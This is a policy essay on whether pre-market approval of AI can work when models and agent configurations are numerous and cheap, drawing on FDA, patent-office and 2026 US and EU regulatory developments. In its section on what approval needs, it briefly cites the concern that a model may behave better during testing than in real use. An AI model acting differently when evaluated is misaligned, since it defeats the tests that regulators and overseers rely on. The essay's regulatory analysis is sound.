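# Whether pre-market approval can work when AI products are many and cheap

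## What is pre-market approval, and does any AI need it today?

Pre-market approval is any rule that forbids selling a product until a gatekeeper has reviewed it and given permission. The gatekeeper is usually a government agency, but it can be a company, as Apple is for its App Store. The best-known example is prescription drugs. In the United States, a manufacturer runs clinical trials, sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and waits for permission to sell the drug. In 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than a hundred people, Congress required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but let them start selling it if the agency didn't object within a set time. In 1962, Congress changed the law so that manufacturers must wait for the FDA's explicit approval and must show that a drug is effective as well as safe.

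Several milder rules are often called pre-market approval too. One is clearance, the FDA's permission to sell a medical device because it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The maker of a home blood-pressure monitor typically gets clearance by comparing its monitor with an older one, called the predicate. The riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, go through a stricter FDA pathway officially called premarket approval (PMA), which is only one example of pre-market approval in the general sense.

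Under conformity assessment, a maker checks its own product against published requirements, sometimes with help from an outside testing body, and declares that the product meets them. The CE mark on a teddy bear sold in Europe is such a declaration, and usually no official has inspected the bear. Registration only requires the maker to enter itself or its product in an official record, and it gives the authority no power to refuse. A large American shampoo maker must list each product with the FDA but can sell it without waiting for a response. Post-market oversight starts once a product is on sale and consists of monitoring, incident reports, recalls and penalties. American carmakers certify their own cars, but the safety regulator can order a recall if the brakes are faulty.

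### One assistant, many products

AI makes it hard to say what "the product" is. Suppose a software company wants to sell online shops an assistant that answers customers' questions. The company downloads an open model, one whose developer lets anyone copy and alter its parameters (the numbers set during training). This is the base model, a general model that people use to make others. The company then trains it further on old support conversations, which is called fine-tuning, and the result is a derivative model. (Merging two models also produces a derivative.) A furniture shop buys the assistant, writes a page of instructions for it, connects it to the order database and lets it refund up to €50 without asking anyone. The shop has now made an agent configuration, which is an existing model together with instructions, tools and permissions, without changing any parameters.

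Each of these steps can add a new hazard. Fine-tuning may make the base model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The shop may raise the refund limit to €5,000, and then the same trick can cost it much more money, even though the model hasn't changed.

A gatekeeper's workload therefore depends on the unit of approval, meaning what each decision covers. If 200 shops buy the assistant, there is one base model, one derivative model and 200 agent configurations. A rule that covers only base models requires one decision, while a rule that covers every configuration requires 200. If each shop changes its settings once a month and every change counts as a new product, the second rule requires 2,400 decisions a year.

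### The question and four tests

Can a gatekeeper with limited staff keep harmful products off the market without also blocking useful ones, when products are numerous and cost little to make? Where such a system has failed, was the cause the number of products or something else, such as a weak legal standard, a small budget or the wrong unit of approval? Both answers depend on what counts as failure. Outsiders can at least partly measure four kinds of failure.

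1. Long delay. Products wait months or years for a decision. The median time from application to decision and the size of the backlog measure this directly.
2. Hazards waved through. The gatekeeper permits products that turn out to be dangerous. Recalls and injury reports give a count, though a regulator that looks harder will also find more.
3. Products on sale without permission. Sellers skip the review. Sales data, test purchases and seizures show roughly what share of the market they hold.
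4. Useful products never offered. Makers give up, or never start, because permission costs too much. This is the hardest to measure, since nobody keeps a record of products that do not exist. Abandoned applications, withdrawals and products on sale only in other countries give indirect evidence.

Improving a regime on one test can make it worse on another. A short queue alone is poor evidence that a regime works, because an agency can clear its backlog by reading less of each application, which lets more hazards through. If it asks for more evidence instead, careful small firms may leave the market while careless ones sell without approval.

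### Proposals for an FDA for AI

The idea of regulating AI like medicine reached a wide audience in May 2023, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Marcus asked for a safety review like the FDA's before any wide deployment, and for an agency that could monitor AI products after release and recall them. His reason was that a company could release a new system to a hundred million people without any outside review. This argument concerns a few products with very many users each, and applies less readily to an assistant that serves one furniture shop.

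*Safe before sale*, a December 2023 report from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compares the oversight of AI with the FDA's regulation of drugs at length. It argues largely from the burden of proof. A drug company has to convince the FDA that its drug is safe, whereas an outsider who worries about an AI model has to find the danger without the developer's data. The report recommends that developers of the most capable general models pass checks at several points, from development to use, and that a regulator have the right to inspect the models.

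The AI Now Institute, an American research organization critical of the large technology firms, drew a different lesson in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), arguing that FDA-style approval fits applications better than base models. This is plausible because FDA reviewers weigh benefit against risk for a stated use in stated patients, and a drug that is acceptable against cancer may be unacceptable against headaches. A base model has no stated use for a reviewer to assess, while the shop's assistant does. But there are more applications than base models, so requiring approval for applications would give the regulator more products to examine. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell have gone on to ask under what conditions approval could work for AI at all.

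### What the law requires now

Some AI needs permission today. Software that looks for cancer in a mammogram is a medical device under American law, and its maker needs the FDA's authorization before selling it. China requires providers of public chatbots to file with the authorities before launch. Neither American federal law nor EU law requires a regulator's approval before the release of general-purpose models or the ordinary assistants that people build on them.

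The American government considered something closer to approval in the spring of 2026. In April the AI company Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that could quickly find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software, and had limited access to a handful of partners. By early May the White House was weighing an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting all new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, though some officials wanted only first access to new models, with no power to block them. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on television that future models might be released only after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* reported his remark and also that the government's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation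 (CAISI), had about 30 staff and had carried out 40 evaluations so far, under voluntary agreements with developers. The 200 shops in the example above would need five times as many evaluations.

Hassett's comparison suggested compulsory review, but the draft that President Trump declined to sign on 21 May already made review voluntary, as *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reported. Trump said then that nothing should get in the way of America's lead over China. The order he signed on 2 June differed little. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) called its text nearly identical to a draft that had leaked on 22 May. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identified two notable changes. The government's period of early access fell from up to 90 days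 to up to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the Secretary of Commerce joined the officials whom the agencies must consult.

Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of how well they attack and defend computer systems. A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may help the government choose those partners. Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm WilmerHale, in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, concluded that the government has no veto and that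 developers keep control of their release dates. The order therefore does not create pre-market approval, because it gives nobody the power to refuse a release.

In practice, the government may have gone further than the text. In July CNBC reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models and had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official replied that the government does not provide approvals for private companies' releases. Outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right, because the administration finished its framework for testing models in August but did not publish it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework, as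 Allen (2026) describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, calls the arrangement "licensing" but notes that nobody outside can be sure which models it covers. If a request from the White House is in effect an order, a few leading developers already need government approval, with no published standard and no clear way to appeal.

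A separate accord covers companies rather than models. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six firms (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI) signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to read the auditors' reports. Its text leaves room for later legislation, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. In December the firms agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The firms do not have to delay any release until the auditors finish.

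Congress could change this. In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain advanced models it judged unsafe. The company would have a right to go to court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) also reports that the senators disagreed over who should run the tests and had published no text. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) describes a related power under discussion, which would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed principles that give the federal government a part in testing, according to *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to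 federal testing role in AI safety framework* (Roll Call, 2026).

Fuller texts followed in early December, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require full pre-market approval, meaning that a developer of an advanced model would need permission before releasing it. Independent verification organizations, not government staff, would assess the models. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect turn the administration's current practice into law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the commerce secretary block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also includes a power to block dangerous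 models, but no binding federal safety standards. None of the three is law, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. All three target the most advanced models, so a shop's AI assistant built on an ordinary open model would probably fall outside them.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding, but its heaviest duties have not begun. They apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses like these, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates. Once the duties apply, most providers in the listed uses will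 carry out the conformity assessment themselves, and an outside body will examine only a minority of systems, including some used for facial recognition. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties, chiefly to document their models and, for the most capable ones, to assess and reduce serious risks. They do not need a regulator's consent before release. A firm that modifies someone else's model can take on some of the same duties. The furniture shop's assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk. Customers must be able to tell that they are talking to a machine, but the shop does not need approval to use it.

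## How many AI products are there, and what do they cost to make?

Nobody has a complete count of AI products, especially of assistants like the furniture shop's. The best public figures cover open models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, where anyone can upload or download one. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the records of all 1.86 million models then on the site and worked out which ones their makers had built from others. The total had reached 2.43 million by January 2026 and 2.96 million by August, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*.

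That is about 75,000 more models a month, or 2,500 a day. The pace may have slowed slightly. AI World (2025) calculated that the first million models took over 1,000 days from March 2022 and the second million took only 335 days, which works out at about 90,000 a month. The 2026 totals exclude models uploaded and deleted between the two dates, so the real slowdown could be smaller.

### Models made from other models

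A large share of these models are derivatives. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, examined 2,556,240 models in February 2026 and found recorded links to related models for 750,495 of them, or 29%. After removing faulty records, they counted about 244,000 fine-tuned models and 14,000 merged ones. Another 270,000 were adapters, which are small add-ons trained without changing the base model's parameters. About 125,000 were quantized copies, which store the parameters less precisely so the model needs less memory and can run on cheaper machines.

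The true share of derivatives is probably higher, because Hugging Face lets makers leave the parent model blank and doesn't check what they enter. *modelDNA* (2026), which presents a method for detecting a model's ancestry, cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of models on the site have no parent listed. Some of those models have no parent, and the rest are derivatives that the counts miss.

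Derivatives also come with less documentation. On Hugging Face, a maker can describe a model's purpose, performance and risks in a model card. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives have cards containing the words "automatically generated" or a similar phrase. A reviewer who started with the maker's description would therefore have less to read about derivatives, which are the most numerous products.

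### One base model or 50,000 products

The number of AI products depends heavily on the unit of approval. Suppose a developer releases a base model and people publish 49 altered versions of it, such as one fine-tuned on Portuguese and one quantized for phones. Suppose also that 1,000 businesses use each of the 50 versions, every business with its own instructions, tools and permissions. A gatekeeper has one product to examine if it approves whole model families, 50 if it approves versions, and 50 × 1,000 = 50,000 if it approves configurations.

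Real families show a similar spread. Laufer and colleagues traced the descendants of Granite 3.1, an IBM language model, and found 146 derivatives over five generations, so the count is either one family or 147 models. Of the original's 18 direct offspring, 13 were quantized copies and five were fine-tuned. A gatekeeper might reasonably exempt the quantized copies, since they are meant to behave like the original, and that would leave five to review. But theCUBE Research advises businesses to test quantized versions separately, because their behavior and security can differ from the original's.

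Counts differ even for the derivatives of a single model family, Qwen, a set of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models and says that others have made over 300,000 from them. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* reported that Hugging Face counted 151,448 on its own site in August 2026. Part of the gap may come from models on other sites, including one that Alibaba runs. The total also depends on which models are counted as derivatives. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000, or more than 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag was included.

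According to the August report, as quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day in the first seven months of 2026. If each needed its own approval, this one family would require roughly 5,500 to 6,400 applications a month.

Agent configurations are harder to count, because most of them never appear on a public site. OpenAI said in January 2024 that users had made more than 3 million custom versions of ChatGPT in about two months. Hugging Face took more than four years to collect that many models. Many of the custom assistants were probably experiments that nobody else used, and the figure is now almost three years old. Tool servers, programs that connect an assistant to an outside service such as a calendar or a database, are fewer. Anthropic said in December 2025 that more than 10,000 active public servers used its Model Context Protocol,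 a common standard for such connections. But one server can be part of any number of configurations, and so can an agent skill, a set of written instructions that an agent loads for a particular job.

A much broader count comes from GitHub, the main site for sharing software code. It had over 5 million AI-related projects in late 2025, up from a million in 2020, according to Stanford figures quoted in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. Many of those are presumably exercises or research code rather than products.

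Some of the uncertainty is about definitions, and better data would not remove it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another company's general model by fine-tuning, scaffolding (building software around the model, such as tools it can use) or other techniques. The definition excludes businesses that use a model as it is for a specific purpose. The furniture shop could fit either description. It connected its assistant to an order database and let it pay refunds, which looks like scaffolding, but it also bought a finished assistant and used it for its intended purpose. The 200 shops in the earlier example could therefore be counted as developers or as customers.

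### How many models anyone uses

Most published models have hardly any users. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied Hugging Face's download records up to August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day. Of 1.88 million models, 851,000 had at least 200 downloads in total, and those accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. The other million or so shared the remaining 2.4%. At the top, 2,875 models, or about 0.15%, took 49.6%. (In its March report Hugging Face attributes that 49.6% to just 200 models. This is probably a slip, since Longpre and colleagues took the top 200 for each of 265 weeks, which gave 2,875 different models.)

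In August 2026, according to theCUBE Research, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of models accounted for 99.2% of downloads. These figures imply that only about 430,000 models had reached 200 downloads, half as many as Longpre and colleagues had found a year before. A model's lifetime total cannot fall, so unless users deleted several hundred thousand fairly popular models, the two sources must count downloads differently. Both put more than half of all models below 200 downloads.

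Because downloads are so concentrated, a gatekeeper could cover nearly all of them by examining only the top 1.5% of models, although that is still about 44,000 of 2.96 million. The greater difficulty is that pre-market approval comes before release, when nobody knows which models will become popular. A gatekeeper could instead let every model onto the market and review the few that become popular, but by then many people would have copies. Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average.

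Many of the most-downloaded models are old. One small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns sentences into lists of numbers so that search software can compare them. It had about 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, years after its release, while no model published in 2026 reached the top 25. In *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, the commentator Friedman found that among the 3,000 most-downloaded models on 9 July 2026, the top 100 took 53.4% of downloads. Reviewing 100 established models is manageable, but it would have to happen after release.

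Downloads are only a rough measure of use. Longpre and colleagues point out that automatic software tests download some models repeatedly without using them. A company, on the other hand, can download a model once and serve a million customers with it. The figures also leave out closed models such as those behind ChatGPT, which people use over the internet without downloading them. A model with few downloads can still pose a large risk, because a criminal who wants a model for writing malicious software needs only one copy.

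Many popular models are not made by large companies. Longpre and colleagues found that companies' share of downloads fell from about 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025, while the share of individual users with no stated affiliation rose from 17% to 39%. Three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models into convenient formats accounted for more than 22% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. If each of these models needed approval, many applicants would be hobbyists or volunteers without a legal department.

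### What it costs to make one

The most advanced models cost so much to train that few companies can attempt it. The investor research site Contrary Research puts the cost of training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at $490 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to the research group Epoch AI. The 2026 figure covers everything the company runs, not just one model, but it gives an idea of what a new competitor would have to raise.

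Fine-tuning an open model can cost less than a laptop. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University spent under $600 fine-tuning a small model from Meta to make a model called Alpaca. Generating 52,000 training examples with an OpenAI model cost less than $500, and renting processors cost less than $100. Training Grok 4 cost about 800,000 times as much as making Alpaca. The same job should be cheaper now, since both processors and models do more for the money.

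A serious professional product costs far more to make than Alpaca did, mostly because of the labor involved. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes how a team of lawyers, other specialists and engineers spent six months refining about 30,000 legal questions to fine-tune CoCounsel, a legal assistant from Thomson Reuters. A law firm might happily pay for that care, but a rival has no technical need to take it before releasing a product.

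An agent configuration needs no training, so its main cost is labour. If an employee of the furniture shop spends eight hours writing and testing the instructions, at €40 an hour, the assistant costs €320 to set up, plus whatever the shop pays for the software. Copying it for a second shop with a different refund limit might take ten minutes and cost less than €7.

### Costs of entry and costs of use

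A maker pays the costs of entry, which are training, fine-tuning and configuration, before the product has its first customer. Running the product is a separate cost that grows with every answer. For companies that fine-tune a closed model on its developer's computers, Qian and colleagues distinguish a fine-tuning fee, which usually depends on the amount of training data, from an inference fee, which depends on how much text the finished model takes in and produces.

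Running costs are falling quickly. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of what models can do, falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs €1 today would cost about 8 cents in a year and less than 1 cent in two.

The rate depends on the test, so applying the 13-fold figure to any particular product is risky. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier analysis in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics questions but only 3.23-fold on a harder set. It also cites an earlier Epoch estimate that ranged from 10-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance.

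The most advanced models are not getting cheaper to build, because developers keep spending more to get ahead. But as models become cheaper to use, derivatives become cheaper to make. Most of Alpaca's budget, for example, went on text generated by another model, and that text costs much less now. Makers can also test a new version on thousands of questions for very little money.

Cheaper use also increases the number of configurations. Suppose the furniture shop's assistant answers 10,000 questions a month at 1 cent each, which comes to €100. If the cost falls 13-fold in a year, the same work will then cost about €8 a month. Setup still costs €320, but an assistant now makes sense for much smaller shops, each of which will want its own refund limit.

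## Why would more and cheaper products overwhelm an approval regime?

As smaller shops get their own assistants, a gatekeeper that approves every configuration will receive more applications. Approval might still work, because the gatekeeper could hire more staff or examine only a few products closely. Whether the extra applications overwhelm it depends on what approval needs to work, how long each review takes, and how much harm a review prevents.

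### What approval needs in order to work

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists conditions drawn from the regulation of drugs and medical devices. It defines approval regulation as a regime in which a firm must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead.

Pre-market approval requires, among other things, that the regulator can tell what the product is. A drug is the same molecule in every pill, so a trial on thousands of patients is good evidence about the next patient. Fine-tuning an AI model or building software around it can change the risks, and it is unclear which changes make a new product. These variations also make evidence hard to pool. A regulator may learn little about one shop's AI assistant from an accident with another shop's, which has different tools and a different refund limit.

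The regulator must also know who makes the products. Drug companies are easy to identify because drug development is expensive and they need patents to profit from it. By contrast, many popular models on Hugging Face come from people with no stated affiliation.

An approval regime also needs tests that measure the risks. Toxicologists know that many drugs strain the liver, and they have standard ways to estimate how often a new one will damage it. AI testers often rely on red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws. Carpenter and Ezell point out that red-teamers tend to look for harms that people have already imagined, and that a model may behave better during a test than in use.

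For approval to work, the regulator must also be able to tell whether a firm has really carried out the tests and whether anyone is developing products in secret. The FDA has a record of every drug in American clinical trials, and insurers rarely pay for unapproved treatments. Similar oversight may be possible for the largest AI models, because training one takes a large data center, whose owner can notice. It is much less plausible for a derivative model that costs a few hundred dollars to train, or for an agent configuration, which may be only a page of instructions on a shop's computer.

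The last condition is a manageable number of firms. Carpenter and Ezell say nobody has proved this, but they suspect approval works best in an industry with a few large companies. In an earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Carpenter stated more directly that approval is more feasible with fewer producers. Large firms have departments that deal with regulators. They also expect to submit more products, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the agency. A volunteer who publishes one model and moves on has no such reason.

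Carpenter and Ezell add that "nothing in this section should be construed as an impossibility result". AI might come to meet the conditions through new policies or changes in the industry. Regulation produced some of the conditions in medicine, such as the FDA's record of trials, and medicine doesn't meet all of them perfectly. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had committed to 85 further studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments.

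### A tenfold rise in submissions

Suppose a regulator has 120,000 reviewer hours a year, the work of about 70 full-time staff. If a proper review takes 40 hours, the regulator can complete 3,000 a year. Now suppose submissions rise to 30,000, which is how many new Qwen derivatives people published about every five months in 2026. With the same staff, the regulator has three ways to respond.

| Response | Reviews a year | Hours per review | Added to the backlog each year | Sold without review each year |
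|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep full reviews for all | 3,000 | 40 | 27,000 | 0 |
| Shorten every review | 30,000 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Exempt 90% of products | 3,000 | 40 | 0 | 27,000 |

If the regulator keeps doing full reviews, the backlog equals nine years' work after one year and eighteen after two. No harmful product is approved without being examined, but most of the useful ones don't reach the market, and their makers have a strong incentive to sell without permission.

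The choice between short reviews and exemptions is closer. Suppose that 1% of the 30,000 products, or 300, are dangerous and that a full review catches half of the dangerous products it covers. If the regulator picks 3,000 products at random for full review, about 30 will be dangerous and the reviews will catch about 15. A four-hour review of all 30,000 catches as many if it detects only 5% of the 300 dangerous products.

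Exemptions look much better if the regulator can tell in advance which products are risky. Suppose the 3,000 products it judges riskiest include 150 of the 300 dangerous ones. Full reviews then catch 75, and four-hour reviews would have to catch 25% of the 300 to match that. The regulator can predict risk fairly well from intended use, since an assistant that gives medical advice is riskier than one that recommends furniture. But it can't use popularity, which becomes clear only after release.

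The regulator could also hire more reviewers. Ten times the submissions would need about 700, which is not outlandish given that American agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell. The industry can pay for some of the staff. In 2008 drug companies' fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA expected to spend on reviewing new drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*.

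Some government offices already handle far more than 30,000 cases a year. The US Patent and Trademark Office has about 8,000 examiners and receives about 600,000 applications a year, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. That is 75 applications per examiner. Hugging Face gains about 2,500 models a day, or roughly 900,000 a year, so at the same pace a gatekeeper would need about 12,000 examiners to read an application for each. This would be expensive but possible. But the patent office manages its volume by spending an average of only 19 hours on each application, and agent configurations would add to the 900,000.

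### When a review is worth its cost

Even a regulator with unlimited staff shouldn't review everything, because some reviews cost more than the harm they prevent. Let *p* be the chance that a product is dangerous, *d* the chance that a review catches the danger, *H* the harm that a dangerous product would do, and *c* the cost of the review to the regulator and the applicant together. On average a review prevents harm worth *p* × *d* × *H*, so it pays for itself if

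*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*.

Suppose that 1% of products are dangerous, and that each review costs $20,000 and catches half of the dangerous products it examines. If a dangerous product would do $10 million of harm, the average review prevents 0.01 × 0.5 × $10 million = $50,000 of harm, well over its cost. If the harm would be only $10,000, the average review prevents $50 of harm and wastes nearly all of the $20,000. Reviews break even when a dangerous product would do $4 million of harm.

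The number of products doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose there are 100,000 products and only 0.01% of them, or ten, are dangerous, but each of the ten would do $1 billion of harm. Reviewing all 100,000 costs $2 billion. If the reviews catch five of the ten, they prevent $5 billion of harm and are worth the cost. So if the worst harm is bad enough, it can make sense to review every product, even when there are many and most are harmless. But the regulator in the earlier example couldn't do that many reviews. At 40 hours each, they would take 4 million hours, 33 times what it has.

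This last result depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure well. If one product in 100,000 is dangerous instead of one in 10,000, the average review prevents only $5,000 of harm, which is less than the review costs. Carpenter and Ezell call this problem Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who described situations in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them.

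The formula also leaves out the cost of delaying or refusing good products. And it gives review the credit for preventing harm that something else might have prevented, such as a quick recall or the maker's fear of a lawsuit. (The economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits with regulation in the 1980s.)

Reviewing a base model can be worthwhile even when its derivatives are too numerous to review individually, because they often inherit the same flaws from it. Suppose a flaw would do $10,000 of harm in each derivative, too little to justify reviewing any of them alone. If 1,000 derivatives would inherit it, the total harm is $10 million, and a $20,000 review of the base model is worth its cost. But that review won't reveal hazards that later fine-tuning or a shop's own settings add. And if the reviewer misses an inherited flaw, all 1,000 derivatives will have it.

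The other reply is that review may get cheaper too, for instance if software runs most of the tests. If a review cost $2,000 and caught as much, it would be worth its cost for any harm above $400,000. But the fall in computing costs that makes tests cheaper also makes products cheaper, so submissions could grow as fast as the number of tests a regulator can afford. The parts of a review that need human judgment will not get cheaper at the same rate.

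### Who applies when products and applications are cheap

An approval that costs the applicant $20,000 would add about 0.004% to the cost of training Grok 4 but would cost more than 33 times as much as fine-tuning Alpaca. A fixed cost like this hardly affects expensive products but can stop cheap ones. If an assistant would save the furniture shop €2,000 a year, the shop will not spend ten times that on permission to use it. It will do without the assistant or use it illegally. Volunteers who give their models away have no revenue to pay for approval.

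So expensive approval would reduce the number of applications, but partly by keeping out useful products. The regulator could make applying cheap instead, but this creates a different problem.

When applying is expensive, makers who expect to fail usually don't apply. Suppose approval is worth $50,000 to a maker. If an application costs $20,000, the maker should expect to gain from applying only if the chance of success is above 40%. If it costs $500, any chance above 1% is enough. Makers with a 5% or 10% chance, who would not have applied at the higher cost, now apply in large numbers, and reviewers spend much of their time on weak products. A language model that drafts applications could have this effect even if the regulator never changed its fee.

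In the drug industry, clinical trials do much of this screening. Carpenter and Ezell observe that the main cost of approval is the experiments that come before the agency's decision. A company that doubts its own drug is less likely to pay for a large trial. If an AI product needs only the results of a $50 automated test, submitting them reveals almost nothing about the maker's confidence. A higher fee would restore some of the screening, though a rich company with a weak product could pay it more easily than a volunteer with a good one. A deposit that the regulator returns on approval would be fairer, since only failed applicants would lose it.

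American patents show that a rejection can fail to settle the matter when repeat applications are cheap. *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (Lemley, 2001) put the average cost of a first application, including lawyers, at $20,000 and that of a follow-up at $5,000. Follow-ups made up 28.4% of filings in the 1990s. Applicants could refile a rejected application as often as they liked, so the only sure way for an examiner to get rid of a persistent applicant was to grant the patent. Regulators could find it even harder to turn away AI developers permanently, because a developer could slightly alter a rejected model and submit it as a new one.

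Rules can limit this. The Hamilton Project's *Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents*, a proposal by the legal scholars Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman, would cap the number of repeat applications for the same invention. It would also change the office's fees, which give it a financial reason to grant patents when money is short. Examination fees cover less than half the cost of examination, and the office makes up part of the difference with fees on patents it has granted.

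### What happens when reviewers hurry

The choice between short reviews and exemptions depends on how much a hurried reviewer misses. Nobody has measured this for AI, but there is evidence from drug and patent reviews.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency promised to decide 90% of applications by a deadline. The deadline was 12 months for most drugs, later cut to 10, and six months for the most urgently needed. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with drugs approved at other times in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). If deadlines made reviewers rush, the drugs approved shortly before them should have had more safety problems after going on sale.

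Drugs approved near a deadline still had more safety problems after the researchers corrected mistakes that the FDA had found in their data. KFF Health News reported the new figures in July 2008. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later left the market or received a black-box warning, the FDA's strongest, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. Carpenter admitted to omitting "four or five" such warnings but said that the FDA had overlooked some as well. The percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, respectively, so a few errors could matter.

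A larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), confirmed the pattern. It first used data on 1,034 drugs approved since 1950 to show that the deadlines changed the FDA's timing. With a six-month deadline, an urgently needed drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. There was no such rush before the deadlines were introduced. The study then followed 337 drugs from the deadline era. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high as for the others, and the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. The withdrawal figure is very imprecise because withdrawals are rare.

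Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm came at the end of the review, when officials settle the label's wording and consult outside experts. In 2003, FDA staff told government inspectors that they rushed to finish labels. But the drugs approved near a deadline weren't chosen at random. Drugs with awkward evidence may take longer to review, and so reach the deadline more often. The researchers compared similar drugs to try to allow for this, but that can't rule it out. They also accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm overall by getting drugs to patients sooner. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

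The patent evidence is stronger because it compares the same reviewers with more and less time. A patent gives its holder the right to stop others from using an invention, not permission to sell it, but examiners still have to decide whether each application meets a legal standard. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used a patent office rule that gives examiners 10% to 15% less time per application after each promotion. For an application in artificial intelligence, a junior examiner gets 45.1 hours and a senior one gets 23.4.

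Frakes and Wasserman used 1.4 million patent applications, handled by about 9,000 examiners, to track how each examiner's decisions changed after promotions. As examiners rose from the lowest grade studied to the highest and their time per application roughly halved, the share of applications they granted (68% overall) rose by 10 to 19 percentage points. They also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer obviousness rejections, which take the most work. The extra patents seem to have been worse. Among applications also filed in Europe and Japan, where examiners spend more on each case, those that American examiners granted after a promotion were less likely to succeed abroad.

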